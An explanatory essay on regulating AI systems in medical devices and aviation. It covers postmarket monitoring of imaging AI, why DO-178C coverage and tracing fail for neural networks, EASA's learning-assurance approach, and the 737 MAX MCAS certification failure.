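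The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to change injury reporting to capture problems specific to AI, such as a mismatch between training data and real patients, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Babic and colleagues are more specific, proposing that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes in a device's training data or conditions of use, along with checks on whether it treats similar patients alike.

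The main objection to monitoring every device is that hospitals will not carry out surveillance that is too expensive or burdensome for their staff, as Coleman (2025) argues in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*. Coleman would rely on general safety processes for most devices and save AI-specific monitoring for those whose results are unpredictable and could seriously harm patients. This is sensible, provided that "unpredictable" includes a program that always gives the same answer to the same scan but gets worse when its patients change, as our scan reader did.

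The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contains the agency's most detailed ideas so far, though only for generative AI. *AI Medical Devices Keep Changing After Clearance* (Goryachev, 2026) lists periodic benchmark tests, clinician review of a sample of results, and tracking of declining performance, all scaled to risk. Comments closed on 19 October.

Monitoring helps only if the method can detect a decline in performance. In the earlier example, the reader marks about 8,900 scans a year as clear, and the number of tumours it misses rises from 10 to 20. A clinician who re-reads a random 500 of those scans can expect to find about 0.6 missed tumours before the change and 1.1 after it, which is too small a difference to detect. If the hospital instead checks the reader's results for the 100 patients who turn out to have tumours, it will see misses rise from 10 to 20, an increase that chance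 alone would rarely produce. The second method is far more likely to detect the change and takes no more work, but the hospital has to wait for the diagnoses and link them to the original scans.

The manufacturer usually cannot do this alone, because the hospital holds the diagnoses. The FDA may not have the staff to do it either. Reuters reports that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in a key FDA unit were laid off or left in early 2025. A lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive expects the agency to end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves" for updates. The FDA is considering whether independent organisations could maintain test data and do some of the pre-sale evaluation, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Such an organisation could also collect diagnoses from many hospitals after a device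 is sold, and would have less reason than the manufacturer to overlook bad results.

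## Aircraft certification and software that learns from data

Aviation regulators try to settle almost every question about an aircraft before it carries passengers, whereas device regulators learn much about an AI product only after hospitals start using it. Legislators trust aviation regulators to do this. Colorado's 2024 act would have exempted any AI system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified, and the EU's AI Act leaves aircraft largely to aviation law. Whether aviation regulators deserve that trust depends on how they would examine software whose behaviour comes from data.

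Suppose a manufacturer wants to fit an airliner with a camera and a neural network that finds the runway in each new image. The network has been trained on several hundred thousand photographs, and the aircraft uses its output to calculate whether it is lined up to land.

### From hazard to evidence

Certification starts with the whole aircraft. Engineers list its functions and classify each possible failure by how severe its effects would be. The severity determines how rare the failure must be and how carefully the manufacturer must develop any software involved. The usual standard for that software is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011.

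| Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate, per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | Every condition, shown to change the result by itself |
| Hazardous: serious injuries, or a crew close to its limits | 1 in 10 million | B | Every decision, both ways |
| Major: much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | C | Every statement |
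| Minor | 1 in 1,000 | D | No set amount |
| None | No limit | E | No set amount |

A failure of the runway camera might count as major if the camera only draws a marker that pilots compare with the view through the window. But if the camera steers the aircraft to touchdown in fog, an error could kill everyone on board, so its software belongs in level A.

The failure rates in the table apply to the aircraft's functions, and DO-178C sets no separate rate for software. Engineers can measure how fast a pump wears out, but a faulty program fails every time a situation triggers the mistake in it. The standard therefore regulates how people develop and check the program, with 71 objectives at level A, 62 at level C and 26 at level D.

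Many of these objectives concern tracing. Zietsman explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) that a level A developer must be able to trace each requirement to the code and the tests, and each piece of code back to a requirement. Code that no requirement calls for counts against the developer even if it works.

A horn that warns pilots about the landing gear shows how this works. The requirement is that the horn sounds if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up. One line of code checks both conditions, and three tests come from the requirement:

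| Test | Altitude | Wheels | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 feet | Up | Horn |
| 2 | 800 feet | Down | Silence |
| 3 | 5,000 feet | Up | Silence |

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Test 1 runs every statement, which is enough for level C. Adding test 2 makes the decision come out both true and false, as level B requires. Adding test 3 shows that the wheels and the altitude can each change the result independently, which satisfies level A.

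Now suppose the programmer typed 2,000 feet instead of 1,000. All three tests still pass, and coverage is still complete. A reviewer comparing the code with the requirement would catch the mistake, and so would a test at 1,100 feet. Coverage is only meant to expose code that the tests never reached, such as a maintenance mode someone forgot to remove.

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, report that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under DO-178.

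### One neuron with full coverage

A neural network consists of many small calculations like this one:

output = max(0, w1x1 + w2x2 + b)

The neuron computes the sum w1x1 + w2x2 + b, where x1 and x2 are the inputs and training sets the weights w1 and w2 and the constant b. If the sum is positive, the neuron outputs it. Otherwise it outputs zero. The code therefore has one decision. Two tests exercise it completely, one with a sum above zero and one with a sum below zero.

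Suppose two training runs produce different neurons. Neuron P has weights 2 and −1 and a constant of 1. Neuron Q has weights 1 and −2 and a constant of 3.

| Inputs (x1, x2) | Neuron P | Neuron Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0, 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 4 | 3 | 0 |

The first two rows give full coverage for both neurons, even by the rule for level A, and the neurons agree on both rows. They disagree on the third row, so at least one of them must be wrong there, even though both had 100 per cent coverage.

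Coverage is even less informative for larger networks. Engineers usually store the weights in a table that a short loop reads, so a single image can run almost every line of code. They could instead require tests to switch each neuron on and off, but a few images might be enough to do that. Testing every combination is impossible, because a network of 300 neurons has up to 2^300 of them, a number with 91 digits.

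Coverage did not catch the wrong altitude in the horn either, but tracing did, because the requirement contained the number 1,000. Tracing can't check neuron P's first weight this way, because no requirement contains its value of 2. The manufacturer can require the camera to find a runway from three kilometres away in daylight, but nobody can derive a weight from that requirement. Training adjusts all the weights together until the network makes fewer mistakes on the photographs. On a strict reading of the tracing rule, every weight is code that traces to no requirement. DO-178C has provisions for data files that a program reads, but they also involve checking the values against requirements.

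According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, conventional methods rely on a designer being able to explain every aspect of a design, which developers of learned systems generally cannot do.

Once training stops, the runway camera's network can give the same output for the same image every time. The difficulty is that nobody can tell in advance what output it will give for a new image. Some accounts attribute the difficulty to randomness instead. EUROCAE, a European body that writes aviation standards, describes AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". That is true of a chatbot that picks its words partly by chance, but it is misleading for the runway camera.

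Testing can fill part of this gap. If a system runs for n hours without failing, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n per hour, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To support a rate of 1 failure in 100,000 hours, the manufacturer needs about 300,000 hours without a failure, which a simulator could provide if its runways look enough like real ones. To support a rate of 1 in 1 billion hours, it needs about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years.

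Mathematical proof avoids this problem for some systems. Levy and Perl describe how Katz and others proved exact safety properties of small networks that advise drones on avoiding collisions. Levy and Perl consider the technique unworkable beyond a few thousand neurons. It also requires a property that engineers can state precisely, such as that the system should not order a sharp turn when the other aircraft is far away, and nobody has a formula for what a runway looks like in a photograph.

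Levy and Perl prefer to estimate failure rates by disturbing inputs at random and counting the errors. On small networks their estimates came within 1 per cent of the exact answer in under 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Their method could be useful where regulators tolerate occasional errors, but its error approaches one percentage point, so it cannot support a claim of one failure in a billion. It also leaves out deliberate attacks, such as someone on the ground trying to fool a runway camera with lights or paint.

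### How regulators are filling the gap

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in writing rules for learned systems. Its central idea is learning assurance, which Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* traces to a joint study with a Swiss AI company, Daedalean. Since nobody can justify the weights one by one, the developer has to justify the data and the process that produced them. For the runway camera, this would involve roughly five steps:

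1. Define where the system may operate, for example in daylight, at paved runways, with at least five kilometres of visibility.
2. Collect and label photographs that represent all of those conditions.
3. Train the network, recording which data and settings produced each version, and test it on photographs kept out of training.
4. Check that the version on the aircraft's computer still behaves like the trained one, since engineers often simplify a network to make it run faster.
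5. Monitor performance in service, and detect when conditions fall outside the definition in step 1.

This method applies the question of coverage to the data instead of the code, which makes it more useful but hard to answer. Suppose ten things affect how a runway looks, such as the sun's height, the surface and the weather, and each has five possible values. That gives almost 9.8 million combinations, so even a million photographs, each showing a different combination, would leave about 90 per cent without an example. The developer has to argue that the network copes with the missing combinations because it has learned from similar ones. EASA sponsored a research project on this problem, but how much evidence is enough remains a matter of judgement.

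Engineers can reduce how much depends on that judgement. According to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), EASA's approach also includes measures to mitigate the remaining safety risk. For example, an ordinary program could compare the camera's output with the aircraft's satellite position and ignore the camera if the two disagree. The manufacturer could verify that program by conventional means.

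EASA formally proposed its approach in NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements apply to aviation only indirectly, because aircraft are in Section B of the Act's product list. Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's main aviation law so that officials writing detailed rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements into account.

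The European Parliament and Council extended this duty in 2026 by adding it to seven more articles of the aviation law, and made Article 108 apply as soon as the amendment took effect. They also specified that the duty should not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. It covers the Act's technical requirements, such as those on data, logs, human oversight and robustness. Unlike the arrangement for machinery, it does not cover the Act's rules on quality management, monitoring in service or incident reports. This omission matters less in aviation than it might elsewhere because airlines and manufacturers must already report safety incidents under separate EU law.

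NPA 2025-07 covers AI that assists people or works with them under their oversight. It leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. In June 2026, EASA published a draft of broader guidance that also discusses systems operating with little or no human intervention. Such guidance helps applicants prepare, but it is not a rule.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a common technical standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft to the FAA, describes a cautious first edition. That edition covers only networks that are trained on labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service, and developers cannot use it for anything above level C. It leaves security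 and human factors to further work, and a later edition should add other kinds of learning.

The level C limit is consistent with how much testing is feasible. A manufacturer could plausibly collect the 300,000 hours of evidence needed for a camera whose failure is classed only as major, but no one could collect the 3 billion hours needed for a camera that lands the aircraft in fog.

The FAA has written principles but has not yet turned them into a method. In its 2024 roadmap, the agency distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. It plans to start with low-risk applications, and it insists on treating AI as an algorithm for which the designer is responsible, never as a copilot. The agency regards broader social questions as outside its authority, but some questions about bias as within it. For example, if a system that monitors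 pilots' health worked better for some ethnic groups than for others, its designer would have to fix that as a safety problem.

| Project | What it covers | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | AI that assists or cooperates with people | Comments closed in March; final version planned for 2027 |
| EASA's second proposal | Rules for particular areas of aviation | Still to come in September |
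| ED-324/ARP6983 | Fixed, supervised models, up to level C | Still in development in June, after missing a target for that month |
| FAA roadmap | Principles and plans | Published in 2024; no accepted method of its own |

The European dates come from EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety* (2026) and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists ED-324 among standards under development, and Zietsman gives December 2026 as its target date. The drafters had to handle about 1,800 comments from a single ballot in 2025, which helps explain the pace.

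### What manufacturers can do now

The FAA's existing rules require a system to do its job without creating an unacceptable hazard, whatever technology it uses, and there is no general ban on learned software. But there is also no accepted method for showing that learned software meets this requirement, so each manufacturer has to invent one and persuade the regulator to accept it. The FAA acknowledges that this uncertainty discourages companies. Urban Air Mobility News reported that the agency planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI early, and to be directly involved in these projects because they are novel.

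Learned software faces fewer obstacles where its failure would have little effect. Level D requires neither tracing requirements to the code nor structural coverage, and level E requires nothing. AI on the ground can also avoid certification. Under the approach that EASA (2026) described to Asian and Pacific regulators in September, an AI tool may need no approval if people fully and independently check its output.

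ACAS X comes closest to being an approved learned system in a safety role. It is a family of collision-avoidance systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. The FAA describes its logic as risk models "developed through machine learning". Since March 2025, EU law has allowed airliners in European airspace to use one version, ACAS Xa, instead of the older system.

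ACAS Xa counts as machine learning only in a loose sense. Engineers wrote a mathematical model of how aircraft approach each other, and a computer searched for the advice that best balanced the risk of collision against unnecessary alarms. The result is a large fixed table, which engineers could inspect and test on millions of simulated encounters. The small networks that Katz and others studied were research systems that imitated a similar table for drones. So regulators have accepted software whose numbers no human chose, but this is weak evidence that they could verify a network that interprets photographs. In its September account, EASA still described AI that assists pilots and air traffic controllers as something companies were exploring.

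### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and an automatic function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. MCAS followed rules that engineers had written by hand and used no machine learning, but the crashes show how certification handled a new automatic function in an old design.

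A certification basis is the set of rules, fixed at a given date, that an aircraft design must meet to be approved. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and in 2017 it approved the MAX as an amendment to that certificate. In general, a manufacturer that changes an existing aircraft must apply current rules to the parts it changes significantly. It can keep older rules for the other parts, and for changes where meeting current rules would be impractical. The FAA let the MAX keep a cockpit that did not fully meet a newer rule on crew alerts, intended to help pilots understand what is wrong when several warnings appear at once. A new medical device similarly benefits from its resemblance to a predicate, a device already legally on the market.

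MCAS compensated for the MAX's larger engines, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing first intended it only for unusual high-speed manoeuvres, where it could move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, where it could move the tail by up to 2.5 degrees and one sensor reading was enough to activate it.

Boeing had to assess the hazards of this new function, and it classified an unintended activation in normal flight as major. Major failures may happen once in 100,000 hours (see the table above), so the design could rely on a single sensor. The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the problem within seconds and follow an existing procedure for a tail that moves by itself.

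The assumption failed in several ways. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted when MCAS moved the tail, but had not simulated the sensor fault that later triggered it. On the flights that crashed, that fault also shook the control column and produced warnings about speed and altitude. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Indonesian crew did not know it existed. They countered it more than 20 times before losing control. The Ethiopian crew, who knew about the first crash, cut power to the tail's motor, but they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand.

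Boeing's own staff did much of the FAA's checking. American law allows the agency to authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve documents on its behalf, and the FAA eventually delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators, concluded in October 2019 that FAA staff had received information about MCAS in fragments and did not know enough about it to judge Boeing's work independently. The panel also criticised the practice of examining an aircraft's changes one at a time, without considering their combined effect on the aircraft and its crew.

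The House of Representatives' transportation committee published the harshest official account in September 2020. It blamed faulty assumptions by engineers, a lack of openness by Boeing's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. It reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. A Boeing engineer had asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor.

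Other findings complicate the case against delegation and old certificates. An expert committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that the FAA's system was sound overall, and that treating the MAX as a new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer. The second conclusion has some merit, because MCAS was new and received its own hazard assessment, which was wrong. A regulator that does all the checking itself can still be misled. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS, although a jury later acquitted one of them.

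In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addressed most of these weaknesses:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a command from the pilot.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical new design feature before it delegates approval of that feature.
- The FAA must approve the employees whom a manufacturer chooses to act on its behalf.
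- The FAA must work with other regulators to re-examine how they approve changes to old designs.

The law also barred the FAA from approving an airliner without a modern alerting system after the end of 2022. Congress then lifted this deadline for two further versions of the MAX, on condition that Boeing made other safety improvements. One new task in EASA's 2026 plan would amend the European rule on changed aircraft, and another would require large aircraft already in service to meet the modern alerting standard as far as possible.

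### Does the strictness protect passengers?

Aviation's record supports the case for leaving AI to an older regime. *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry* (Barr and Imroz, 2025) calls the industry an "optimal platform" for countering AI's weaknesses because its rules are so strict. A bank can put an AI agent in front of customers and explain its controls when an examiner asks, but the maker of a runway camera has to convince the regulator first. If nobody knows how to verify the camera at level A, it can't be used on the aircraft.

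This default also deals with some failures that other regimes handle badly. The draft standard excludes models that keep learning in flight, so passengers should get the version that was approved. Zietsman describes a related rule under which aviation developers who want to rely on an approved software tool in a new environment must show that the approval still holds. An American hospital that installs new scanners has no comparable duty for the AI that reads its scans.

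Refusing to certify a system can also lead to deaths. EASA notes that some AI applications could improve safety in ways that conventional methods cannot. If a runway camera would have prevented a few bad landings, refusing it harms passengers, but investigators will never list its absence among the causes of a crash.

The 737 MAX supports a less reassuring view, that certification is strict only once engineers have put a function in the right category. The MCAS code met its requirements, so it could have had perfect tracing and coverage. The mistake came earlier, when Boeing decided how severe an MCAS malfunction would be. Levy and Perl's statement about DO-178 can therefore be true even though software that worked as specified contributed to 346 deaths.

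The draft standard for learned systems relies on the same decision. Its main safeguard is the limit at level C, which corresponds to major failures. Boeing put MCAS in that category for normal flight, so a learned function with the same assessment would have been eligible. The first edition also leaves out human factors, which is where Boeing's assessment went wrong. EASA's framework covers them, and the agency warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. But a developer still has an incentive to assume that an attentive pilot will catch the network's mistakes, because that assumption lowers the assigned severity and therefore the amount of evidence required.

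AI can also be used in aviation outside the certified parts of the aircraft. EASA's ten finalists for an AI competition in September 2026 included a system that helps crews compare their options in flight and another that helps engineers with certification paperwork. The maker of the cockpit system told AVweb that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That may be right, but it needs testing with tired pilots and several alarms sounding, since Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS. If certification engineers begin to rely on AI compliance checks without repeating them, the AI's mistakes could also affect many ordinary systems.

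Aircraft certification is probably the best of the older regimes at stopping an unverified learned system that a manufacturer openly presents as new and critical. It is less reliable when the manufacturer presents a function as a small change, or as advice that a pilot can ignore. In the United States, the 2020 law reduces the weakness around small changes, provided the FAA has enough specialists to question what manufacturers disclose.

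Accident records cannot yet settle the matter. Few learned systems have safety roles, so the absence of crashes caused by them mostly reflects how little they have flown. If 100 airliners carried the runway camera and each flew 3,000 hours a year, a year without a serious failure would support a failure rate no higher than about 1 in 100,000 hours. The same fleet would need 10,000 years without one to support a rate of 1 in a billion hours.

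Aviation investigators recover flight recorders and publish detailed findings, so they should learn more from each failure than device regulators do. But an airliner's standard recorders store only flight data and sound. To find out why the system misidentified a taxiway as a runway, an investigator would also need the camera's images and the exact version of the network that processed them.
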